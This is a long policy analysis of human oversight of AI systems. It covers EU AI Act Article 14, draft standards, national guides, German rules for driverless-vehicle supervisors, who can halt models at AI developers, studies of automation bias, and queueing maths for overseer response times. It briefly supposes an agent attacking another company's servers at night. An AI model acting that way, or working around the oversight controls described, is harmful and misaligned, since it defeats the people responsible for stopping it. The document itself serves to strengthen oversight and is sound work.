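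On 7 October 2026, when the German enquiry closed, the text was still a draft and CEN and CENELEC had not announced a result. Under CENELEC's rules, a committee can skip the formal vote and publish if the enquiry meets the approval criteria and the committee accepts no technical changes. Skipping the vote seems unlikely, because the same committee's draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January. ETUC reported that too few countries were in favour and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. A consultant working for the Commission also has to assess the text, normally within five weeks of a request, according to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*. The Commission then decides whether to cite it.

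The committee's draft on risk management gives a rough idea of the timing. It entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a publication date of 30 March 2027. If the oversight standard took as long, it would appear around the end of June 2027, five months before the duties for hiring and credit systems begin. The committee has set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but a failed enquiry could easily delay the standard by five months.

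### International standards on control and its transfer

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also published documents on human control. These documents don't by themselves give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but companies that sell in several countries often prefer to use them.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, provides a framework for making automated AI systems controllable. It covers observing and changing a system's state, transferring control and the cost of doing so, reacting to uncertainty during the transfer, and verifying that the arrangements work (IEC, 2024).

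The part on transfer usefully adds to Article 14, which lists an overseer's powers but doesn't discuss the handover. If the purchasing manager takes over from the agent at 2 a.m., she first has to find out which orders it has sent and which are still in the queue. The agent may keep ordering while she reads. It may also release control before she has taken it, or each may wait for the other. All of this takes time, so a company that measures its response time only up to when she opens the alert will underestimate it.

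The specification fits less well with Article 14 on who intervenes. In ISO and IEC's general AI vocabulary, a system is controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene in it, so the controller could be another machine. A system could meet this definition without complying with Article 14, which requires human overseers.

ISO/IEC 42105 is more directly about oversight. ETUC describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems and says a ballot on the draft closed on 19 February 2026. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft. The standard's title suggests that even the final version will mainly contain recommendations, which companies can adopt selectively. It could still serve as evidence of good practice, for instance if a regulator wanted to argue that a provider had ignored what others in the field consider normal.

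### Spain's guide

Companies that don't want to wait for the European standard can use a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). The agency developed it in a regulatory pilot with companies and outside experts. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards and the law change. It explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using two invented cases: a system that proposes amounts of social aid for families and a smart insulin pump.

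AESIA recommends that business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors all take part in governing a high-risk system. It also recommends training everyone who interacts with the system and assessing what they have learned. For the pump, the doctor in charge has to validate or adjust each dose. The guide doesn't cover who does this when the doctor is off duty.

For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends keeping a human in the loop, even when there are many decisions. It is wary of on-the-loop oversight, by which it means reversing the system's actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. This worry is reasonable, but AESIA acknowledges that humans often can't approve every action when volumes are high, which is also when approval fatigue is most likely.

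The pump also shows why an approval step needs a response time. The system proposes a dose, and the patient can refill the pump and take it only after the doctor validates it. A six-hour wait for the doctor's answer would make no difference to a family's aid application, but a diabetic patient may need the insulin much sooner. AESIA requires a way to deactivate any system immediately and a plan for restoring the process it supports. But deactivating the pump wouldn't help this patient, who would still be without a validated dose. The guide lists 32 items of documentation, including the level of autonomy and the procedure for interrupting the system, but none of them is a response time.

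The guide's best idea is probably the "forced error" mode, a function the provider builds in to produce deliberate mistakes so that the deployer can test whether overseers notice them. In the pump example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a real one. Deployers can use it before launch and in training.

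Testing produces evidence about the people who will do the job, which a certificate of attendance doesn't. A deployer could also time them, although AESIA doesn't suggest it. The main weakness is that people who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

### The NIST and Singapore frameworks

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes, leaving organisations to work out the details. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, an article on a compliance company's website, highlights two of these outcomes. Govern 2.1 calls for clear, documented roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and Map 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes.

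Two other outcomes are more relevant to intervention. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Measure 2.6 covers safety, including whether the system can fail safely, and mentions that safety metrics should reflect response times for failures.

The framework therefore touches on all four questions, but it leaves the answers to the organisation. A company could record a measured response time of three days without contradicting Measure 2.6. NIST's framework may still matter in Montana, because a deployer that based its risk management policy on it would find that Manage 2.4 covers deactivation, which the state's Act doesn't explicitly require.

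Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends restricting in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can use. It also recommends checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advises organisations to keep checking whether this oversight works.

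For the purchasing agent, the restrictions would matter more than the checkpoints. A company might well require approval only for orders above 2,000 euros, which would have let every 500-euro duplicate through, but a nightly spending limit would have stopped them. The agent waits at a checkpoint for approval, and Singapore's framework doesn't set a general time limit for the approver. Office supplies can wait until morning, but if an agent managed something urgent, an open-ended wait would cause the same problem as with the insulin pump.

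| Document | Who intervenes? | How quickly? | By what means? | What happens if nobody does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 (headings) | "Designated persons" | "Reaction timeframe" | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | A block on unreviewed biometric outputs; no heading for other uses |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (abstract) | Not specified | Covers the cost of transferring control | Transfer of control, change of state | Covers uncertainty during a transfer |
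| AESIA's guide | People in a governance structure that the deployer adapts | Immediate deactivation; no limit for the overseer | Approval, reversal, deactivation | In the loop, the action waits |
| NIST framework | People with documented roles | Response times as a metric; no limit | Supersede, disengage, deactivate | The system should fail safely |
| Singapore framework | People who approve at checkpoints | No general limit | Approval, backed by monitoring | At a checkpoint, the agent waits |

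### Should a general standard contain numbers?

The argument for numerical time limits is that people can check them. If a standard required a stop control to take effect within ten seconds, a tester could quickly identify products that fail. After an accident, investigators could compare the system's records with the limit to determine whether the intervention came too late. Limits would also protect providers that pay for fast controls and risk losing sales to cheaper competitors that don't.

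The obvious objection, as with a general law, is that no single limit suits every system. Langer and colleagues object more broadly that an exhaustive checklist would be hard to write, because one could derive endless requirements from Article 14, down to the maximum time someone may spend on an oversight task. They also doubt that completing such a checklist would be enough to reduce the risks.

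Numerical targets can also distort what people do. If a company judges its night staff on whether they acknowledge alerts within four minutes, they will meet the target, but some will do it by dismissing alerts without reading them.

A badly chosen time limit is more dangerous in a harmonised standard than in a voluntary guide, because following the standard gives the provider a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity. If the standard allowed more time for intervention than a system needed to do its damage, a provider could follow it, benefit from the presumption and sell a system that nobody could stop in time.

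A middle course is to make each provider state and justify a response time for its own system. Carmakers already do something similar under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. They work out how long a fault can last before it may become dangerous, and the standard doesn't set one interval for every function. The clause on "Reaction timeframe" may be an attempt at the same approach, judging by its position in the European draft.

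This deals with the objection about different contexts, but it lets the provider choose its own target. The purchasing agent spends 1,500 euros a minute on duplicates. If its provider treats a loss of 5,000 euros as unacceptable, the time to harm is three minutes and 20 seconds. If the provider chooses 100,000 euros, the time is about 67 minutes. Both calculations are correct, but a provider that wanted an easy target would prefer the second.

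So the standard would have to make the provider state and defend the threshold too. For purchasing, it might be better to let the customer choose it. A loss of 100,000 euros that a supermarket chain could absorb may bankrupt a small bakery, and the provider can't know which of them will buy the agent. But it can tell either customer how fast losses could build up and how long the system takes to send its first alert. The choice is harder for hiring and medical systems, because the harm falls on applicants and patients, who choose neither the system nor the threshold. It would be a mistake to let the provider and deployer set the threshold alone in those cases.

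The justification may also go unread. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, providers assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. A poor argument could remain in the technical documentation for years, and consultants will probably sell templates for writing these justifications.

Even so, regulators and deployers can use a written time limit for intervention. A regulator could compare the limits set by several providers of similar hiring tools, and if six allowed an hour and the seventh a week, it could ask the seventh to justify the difference. A deployer could run a drill before buying a system. If its overseers took nine minutes to intervene and the provider's instructions allowed five, the deployer would know that it couldn't use the system as instructed.

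Requiring providers to declare their own time limit for intervention therefore seems better than setting a universal limit or none, as long as they also have to state when timing starts, what loss they consider unacceptable and how they tested the figure with real overseers. Fixed limits make more sense in standards for a single type of product, where the hazards are similar enough for one number to fit. The committees that write those standards could start from the figures that providers had declared.

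## Who intervenes: naming the overseer and checking that they can do it

A rule has to identify who will intervene, and someone has to check that this person can do it. A provider may have tested its response time with well-trained overseers, but that doesn't help a customer whose only night-shift worker has never seen the stop control.

Existing rules vary a lot in how precisely they identify the overseer. This table runs from the least precise to the most.

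| How the rule identifies the overseer | Real example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A human" | GDPR, Article 22: the right to obtain human intervention | Which person, and what they must know |
| A role | German law on highly automated cars: the driver, meaning whoever activates the system | Whether the driver understands the system's limits |
| A role with qualifications and authority | EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Who is on duty at a given hour |
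| A licensed individual on duty | US nuclear regulations: a licensed senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running | Whether they would notice a problem in time |

Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German Road Traffic Act, anyone who activates a highly automated driving function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even if they aren't steering. Nobody has to appoint an overseer, because the person who switches the system on becomes one. This rule wouldn't work for the purchasing agent, which has been running since somebody switched it on months ago.

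The nuclear rule is the easiest to check because the licence belongs to an individual who has passed the regulator's examination for that plant. An inspector can visit the control room at any hour and ask to see it.

Naming the overseer more precisely isn't always better. A policy that names one person is wrong whenever that person has changed jobs or is on holiday, so naming a post and keeping a rota of who fills it usually works better.

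### Germany's technical supervisor

A driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to count as its driver, so Germany created the role of "technical supervisor" in 2021. The Road Traffic Act now allows vehicles to drive themselves in approved areas under this supervisor, defined as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and clear it to carry out certain manoeuvres.

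The supervisor doesn't drive. Nor do they have to watch all the time, because the vehicle must be able to cope without permanent monitoring. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle stops in as safe a place as possible, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. In some situations the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre instead, but the vehicle carries it out by itself, and must not do so if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. Steering from a distance is a separate activity, which Germany allowed under an ordinance in 2025, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

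The Act gives the supervisor four duties:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle indicates, and clear it if the data allow a judgement and it doesn't endanger traffic
- deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed to keep traffic safe
- contact the passengers immediately, and take the necessary safety measures, when the vehicle goes into its safe stopped state

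All four duties begin only when the vehicle signals or does something. If it is driving badly without detecting a fault, the supervisor has the power to deactivate it but no explicit duty here to notice the problem.

The rules on qualifications are stricter than those in the AI Act. A 2022 ordinance requires, broadly, a technical qualification, training and a driving licence. When the Federal Motor Transport Authority needs the details to monitor safe operation, it can obtain the supervisor's first and last name and proof of their qualifications from the vehicle's keeper, typically the company that runs it. The authorities that approve operating areas can do the same. Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires competence, but it doesn't give any authority a specific right to ask who the overseer is.

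The Act also makes the keeper, rather than the manufacturer, responsible for ensuring that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works and how to supervise it.

These provisions don't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. The keeper must record when the supervisor cleared a manoeuvre and which commands the vehicle received from outside, but the required data doesn't include the name of the person who sent them. To find out who acted at a particular time, an investigator would have to compare the log with the company's rota.

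As of May 2026, companies had not introduced driverless vehicles in Germany in significant numbers, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. So although the technical supervisor is a good example of how to write a rule, nobody yet knows how well it works with thousands of vehicles on the road.

### How naming fails

A provider and a deployer can each assume that the other is monitoring the system. Suppose the purchasing agent's provider runs it as an online service and receives error reports from it. The customer might think that the provider would notice 1,080 duplicate orders, while the provider regards ordering as the customer's business. Both assumptions are understandable. The Act lets the provider leave some measures to the deployer, so the instructions for use are the obvious place to specify who monitors what, preferably with a plain statement such as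 "we do not monitor your orders".

The same confusion can arise inside one organisation. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to air traffic control, where AI tools predict collisions and suggest new flight paths, and listed unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk. Their own description leaves these responsibilities unclear. In one place, it gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable a malfunctioning system, but in another it leaves decisions about activating and deactivating systems to supervisors. In an emergency, a controller might waste a minute seeking permission they already have.

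A second reviewer or a committee may also have no real power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Even overseers with formal authority to override a system may be reluctant to use it, perhaps because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that paperwork can make this worse, because someone who has to file a report after every override may let an output through when they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. A company that wants its overseers to sometimes disagree with the system should also ask them to justify a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing isn't always the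 easier option.

Alerts can also be missed between shifts. If one arrives at 5.58 a.m. and the night shift ends at six, each shift may leave it to the other. Some overseers don't work in shifts. In Gaube and colleagues' example of automated insulin delivery, the main real-time overseer is the patient, who has full authority to override the pump or switch it off but is asleep for much of the time it is working. Manufacturers address this with an alarm that gets louder. Unlike a patient, a company that runs an AI agent at 2 a.m. can usually hire a night shift to oversee it.

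Finally, one person may have too many systems to oversee. Air traffic supervisors can split a busy sector between controllers and merge quiet ones to adjust each person's workload as traffic changes. A company that names one duty officer for forty AI agents can't do this. It may still comply with a rule that requires a named overseer, even though the officer can't keep up when three agents go wrong at once.

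### Several overseers with different powers

Larger organisations often need more than one kind of overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers: real-time overseers who act on single outputs, systemic overseers who look for patterns and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers who enforce legal and contractual obligations.

In the hiring example, a tool transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Its transcripts are worse when the audio is poor, and worse still if the applicant's first language isn't English. A worse transcript can lower the applicant's score.

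| Overseer | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | One applicant's recording and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant themselves |
| Technician (systemic) | Benchmarks, and differences between groups over time | Warn the others; stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness problems | Warn the others; stop the scoring; suggest solutions |

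The hiring manager is likely to notice a bad transcript first, but the interventions listed for her don't include stopping the tool. If she realises on Friday that it garbles the speech of everyone with a strong accent, she can disregard her own applicants' scores. Her colleagues will keep using their applicants' scores until the technician or the compliance officer acts, and both may be away until Monday.

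One reason to limit her powers is that a single irritated manager shouldn't be able to halt recruitment across a company for a month. But she could be allowed to pause the tool for a few hours while someone senior decides whether to restart it. A needless pause would delay recruitment only briefly, while applicants could lose jobs if the tool kept running when it should have been paused. The case for letting junior staff pause a system is even stronger when the system spends money or acts every few seconds.

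The layers also work at different speeds. In the air traffic example, systemic overseers review trends weekly or monthly, although they can act at once after a serious incident. For insulin pumps, routine clinical reviews are quarterly. These reviews are good for finding gradual deterioration that nobody would spot in a single case, but they can't replace the person on duty. Article 26(2) doesn't distinguish between the layers, so a deployer might try to satisfy it with a compliance officer who reads a monthly report. For most systems that would be a poor reading of "human oversight", and for the purchasing agent a monthly check would be close to useless.

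### Who can halt a model at an AI developer

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to train further or release. These frameworks mostly name posts and committees.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the final decision on deployment to the chief executive or someone they designated. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided together. The policy did not name the officer, but Anthropic had announced in October 2024 that its co-founder Jared Kaplan held the post. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer, referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies"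 and giving three internal councils as examples without stating which would decide in a given case.

Companies revise these documents often and may have reassigned these powers since. From the versions described here, an outsider could identify who was answerable for a release at OpenAI and Anthropic, and could make a reasonable guess for Google DeepMind.

It was much harder to work out who could stop a model that was already running, because the published frameworks largely left this to internal procedures. Executives can take days or weeks to approve a release, but a researcher who sees an agent attacking another company's servers at 3 a.m. needs to know whether she can stop it herself or has to wake someone first. It is understandable to keep details such as telephone numbers internal, but a company that lets any engineer on duty halt a model could publish that rule without revealing anything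 sensitive.

### Whether a named person can do the job

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These are a useful check on anyone a rule names as overseer. All four are necessary, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly.

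Germany's technical supervisor does well on two of the conditions. The Act gives them causal power by letting them deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it supports epistemic access by requiring the vehicle to send data along with its proposals.

German law does less to support the supervisor's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person can't help daydreaming. The law reduces this problem by not requiring constant watching, but the supervisor still has to be alert when a signal comes. The supervisor's intentions may also be compromised, because the supervisor probably works for the keeper, who loses money while the vehicle stands still.

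This is a mild form of what the paper calls a role conflict. The stronger form arises when the overseer also uses the system to do another job. A human resources manager may have to make hiring fairer and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whose applications look weaker, she can't fully do both, and her employer probably judges her on how strong her candidates are.

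Some obstacles affect several conditions at once. An overseer with three seconds to react to a warning may not understand it in time, and may also lack real causal power if the override is available only for a moment. Sterz and colleagues give conditions to test, but deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because that depends on the system.

### What professionals did with a biased system

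The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments on whether overseers prevent discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The team began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played the part of applicants. As a stand-in for work, each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much of the proceeds to pay back.

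The researchers then trained models to predict applicants' performance from their characteristics. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Adding those two characteristics raised accuracy from about 85% to about 91%, although the team didn't check this on separate data.

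In the main part of the experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 had no AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. They saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they picked did well.

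The participants were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The recommendations still changed whom participants picked. Without AI, participants discriminated slightly against men. Fair models removed this bias, while generic models turned it into discrimination against women. Generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, and fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences mattered just as much with AI as without it.

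Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This seems right for single choices, but a small influence repeated over thousands of choices reversed the direction of the gender bias. An auditor who looked at one overseer's decisions might see independent judgment and miss this pattern.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, suggests that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports the more modest claim that oversight probably reduced discrimination without preventing it. It compared people who had AI with people who didn't, but had no group in which a generic model decided alone. Participants ignored the generic model's advice so often that they probably discriminated against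 women less than it would have alone, but they also rejected a lot of good advice.

Caution is also warranted because adding up numbers for a few euros is very different from a real job. The participants were also paid to pick good performers, and nobody had appointed them to look for unfairness, but real hiring managers have much the same incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

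### Automation bias, and what training and design can do

Other professionals have made the opposite mistake and followed wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience, from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

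The study was small, and it would be wrong to assume that overseers always defer. The EDPS also cites police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed an algorithm's assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend. Frequent agreement doesn't by itself show automation bias, because the algorithm may often have been right. Showing bias requires evidence of what people do when the system is wrong.

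Together, the findings on radiologists and hiring professionals make it hard to predict how a given overseer will fail. A rule that only warns people about automation bias, as Article 14(4) more or less does, might lead some overseers to ignore good advice.

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from poor training and design, which organisations can fix. Sterz and colleagues cite encouraging research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting them later. That is different from just telling people that errors exist. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them.

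Design can also help. The system's output can't anchor overseers' judgement if they form their own opinion before they see it. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide also seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although they like the system less. Both approaches take time, so an employer who wants faster decisions will be tempted to drop them.

Another design limits what reaches the overseer. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person picks one. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from this set. This design weakens oversight because nobody reviews the single answers, and some of those will be wrong.

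Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is. Organisations can improve oversight, but they can't assume that a particular course or screen design has done so until they measure it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task themselves, which may erode the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, a radiologist who qualified before her hospital bought an AI tool may be worse at overseeing it after five years of using it.

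When the AI Act was still a proposal, *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, a notice from the German economic research institute ZEW, recommended writing empirical tests of oversight into the Act and giving decision-makers feedback so that they could learn from past decisions. Article 14 as enacted requires neither.

### Testing an overseer

Checking an overseer against a checklist takes little effort. Langer and colleagues give three example items: the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. But every radiologist in the mammogram study could have met all three conditions and still missed the errors.

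In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while a tester recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs. This is much easier if the tester has planted the errors, as in the "forced error" mode that Spain's AESIA recommends, because otherwise nobody knows how many errors there were to find.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, so a tester has to count an overseer's false alarms as well as the errors they catch. Otherwise, an overseer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If 20 of 200 outputs contain planted errors, that overseer catches all 20 but also rejects the 180 outputs without planted errors.

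| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 60 of 180 (33%) | 2 of 180 (1%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.7 | 2.5 |

A catches more errors than B, but signal detection theory treats the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones and the willingness to raise the alarm as separate quantities. The usual measure of that ability is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. B has the higher *d′* but intervenes too rarely. If she objected more readily, until she also caught 90% of the errors, the standard model predicts that she would reject only about 10% of correct outputs, compared with A's 33%.

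B therefore mainly needs clearer guidance on when to override, which the Joint Research Centre's participants asked for. A needs better information or more training, because reducing her false alarms through instructions alone would make her miss more errors.

However, 20 planted errors are too few for a perfect score to prove much on its own. Someone who misses one error in seven would still catch all of them about 5% of the time.

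Recording why an overseer failed to correct an error is also useful. They may have lacked the relevant information, overlooked it or misread it. They may also have understood the problem but thought they weren't allowed to act, or tried to act and found that their login didn't work. More training would help overseers who overlook or misread information, but it wouldn't fix a broken login.

Self-control and intentions need more realistic tests. To test self-control, a tester can plant errors near the end of a night shift, when attention is likely to be worst. To learn about intentions, they can include errors that are expensive for the employer to correct, such as a wrongly approved loan to a profitable customer. If overseers catch the cheap errors but let the expensive ones through, the problem is probably their intentions rather than their ability to spot errors.

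Overseers will still know they are being tested, and one error in ten outputs is far more than most real systems produce. Airport security deals with this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage during ordinary shifts. A deployer could do the same with an AI system if it could reliably block the planted output before it took effect. AESIA is right to keep deliberate errors out of live use when there is no such safeguard.

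Empirical tests need people who know how to run studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining them with checklists, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist result is unclear. It might be better to decide by the stakes, since a clear checklist result can still be wrong. A system that can do serious or irreversible harm within minutes should need an empirical test however good its paperwork is. Providers could make testing easier for small deployers by supplying a set of planted errors with the product.

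Fairness is the hardest to test, because people disagree about what it is and a single decision rarely shows whether a tool is fair. Showing a hiring manager one unfair score may not test anything, since she has no way of recognising it. A better test would be to give the technician several hundred scores in which applicants with a particular accent come out ten points too low, and see whether she stops the tool.

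## How quickly: working out and stating a response time

An overseer who catches every planted error can still fail if she catches them too late. A hiring manager who takes an hour to correct a score probably hasn't harmed anyone, but the purchasing agent spends 90,000 euros on duplicates in that time. To set a response time, an organisation has to work out how soon a system's mistakes would cause unacceptable harm and how long its own people would take to stop them.

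### The condition that oversight has to meet

Five things have to happen between the first sign of a problem and the moment an intervention takes effect. Monitoring software or a person notices that something is wrong, an alert goes out, an overseer becomes free to open it, she judges what to do, and she does it. Each step takes time, so people can prevent the harm only if:

*time to notice + time to alert + time waiting for a free overseer + time to judge + time to act < time to harm*

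The left-hand side is the response time. This table divides it up for the purchasing agent, using invented figures.

| Term | What it covers | Minutes | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the first duplicate order until the monitoring software recognises a pattern | 2 | The provider, which designs the monitoring |
| Alert | Until the alert reaches the duty officer's phone | 1 | The provider and the deployer, whose systems both handle the message |
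| Wait | Until the duty officer has finished with earlier alerts | 6 | The deployer, which decides how many people are on duty and what else they do |
| Judge | Until she has decided to block the agent | 4 | The deployer, which trains her, and the provider, which decides what the alert shows |
| Act | Until the block takes effect | 1 | The provider, which builds the control, and the deployer, which gives her a login and the authority to use it |

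The response time is 2 + 1 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 14 minutes. At 1,500 euros a minute, the agent spends 21,000 euros before it stops. Neither organisation controls all 14 minutes, so neither can promise a response time without figures from the other.

If the company can tolerate a loss of 6,000 euros, the time to harm is four minutes. A second duty officer might remove the wait, but the other steps would still take eight minutes. Even an officer who opened the alert at once and blocked the agent without thinking would be too late, because noticing, alerting and blocking alone take four minutes. So a human response alone can't meet the limit, however many people the company hires or trains.

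The company could accept a larger loss, have the agent pause by itself, or slow the agent down. Slowing it down would help only partly. The agent places about six duplicates in two minutes, and if the software needs six to recognise a pattern, those six will cost 3,000 euros at any speed. That leaves 3,000 euros of the acceptable loss for the remaining 12 minutes, so the agent could place no more than one order every two minutes, a sixth of its present speed.

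Other systems make it easier to gain time. A hiring tool that holds its rejection emails until the next afternoon gives overseers most of a day to find a mistake, and few applicants would mind the delay. In cases like this, the time to harm is partly a design choice, and lengthening it may be much cheaper than hiring a night shift.

Weapons developers have often reduced the time available for human judgment instead. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes software that shortens the steps leading to an attack from hours to minutes or even seconds. People can't speed up their judgment at the same rate, and the column questions how much control they can realistically exercise in real time.

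### Waiting for a free overseer

The time an alert spends waiting depends on how many other alerts the overseer has to deal with. It is the easiest part of the response time to forget, because a test with one overseer and one alert doesn't include any waiting.

Suppose alerts arrive at random, 10 an hour on average, and an overseer spends an average of five minutes on each. She is busy for an average of 50 minutes an hour, and the average alert waits 25 minutes before she opens it. The wait is this long because alerts sometimes arrive in bunches, and with only ten spare minutes an hour, she takes a long time to catch up.

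These figures come from queueing theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with waiting lines. If *λ* is the number of alerts arriving per hour and *μ* is the number one overseer can handle per hour, the average wait in hours is:

- one overseer: *W* = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))
- two overseers sharing a queue: *W* = *ρ*² / (*μ*(1 − *ρ*²)), where *ρ* = *λ* / (2*μ*)

With *λ* = 10 and *μ* = 12, the first formula gives a wait of 10/24 of an hour, or 25 minutes. In the second, *ρ* is about 0.42 and the wait is about one minute, so adding one person cuts the wait by about 96%.

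| Alerts per hour | Share of time one overseer is busy | Average wait, one overseer | Average wait, two overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 63 seconds |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 80 seconds |

At 12 alerts an hour, one overseer never catches up and the queue keeps growing.

The formulas assume that alerts arrive independently, that overseers take them in order, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alerts take less than the average and a few take much longer. They describe a long-run average. Adding a second overseer brings the full benefit only if both overseers have the logins and authority to deal with every alert.

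If every alert took exactly five minutes to handle, the average wait for the single overseer would fall to 12.5 minutes. But in real workloads, one fault often sets off several alerts at once, which makes waits longer. An organisation can have urgent alerts handled first if the software can identify them.

Removing false alarms can help as much as hiring more overseers. If four of the ten alerts an hour are false and the provider can filter them out, the average wait for a single overseer falls from 25 minutes to five. But if the provider does this by making the monitoring less sensitive, the time to notice will lengthen.

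An average also doesn't show how long the worst cases take. These formulas give the purchasing agent's average wait of six minutes when one duty officer receives about six or seven alerts an hour. Under the same assumptions, one alert in 20 waits more than about 26 minutes. Even if the other steps took no longer than usual, the response would then take 34 minutes and the agent would spend 51,000 euros. A company that plans around the average will often respond too slowly.

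Good staffing is hard to maintain because it looks wasteful. With 10 alerts an hour, each of two overseers is busy for only 25 minutes in the hour. A manager who wants to save money will notice the other 35 minutes, but won't see the harm in removing an overseer until something goes wrong.

### How nuclear regulators compare the times

The nuclear industry has the most developed practice for comparing the time people need with the time they have. In the United States, much of it goes back to ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS).

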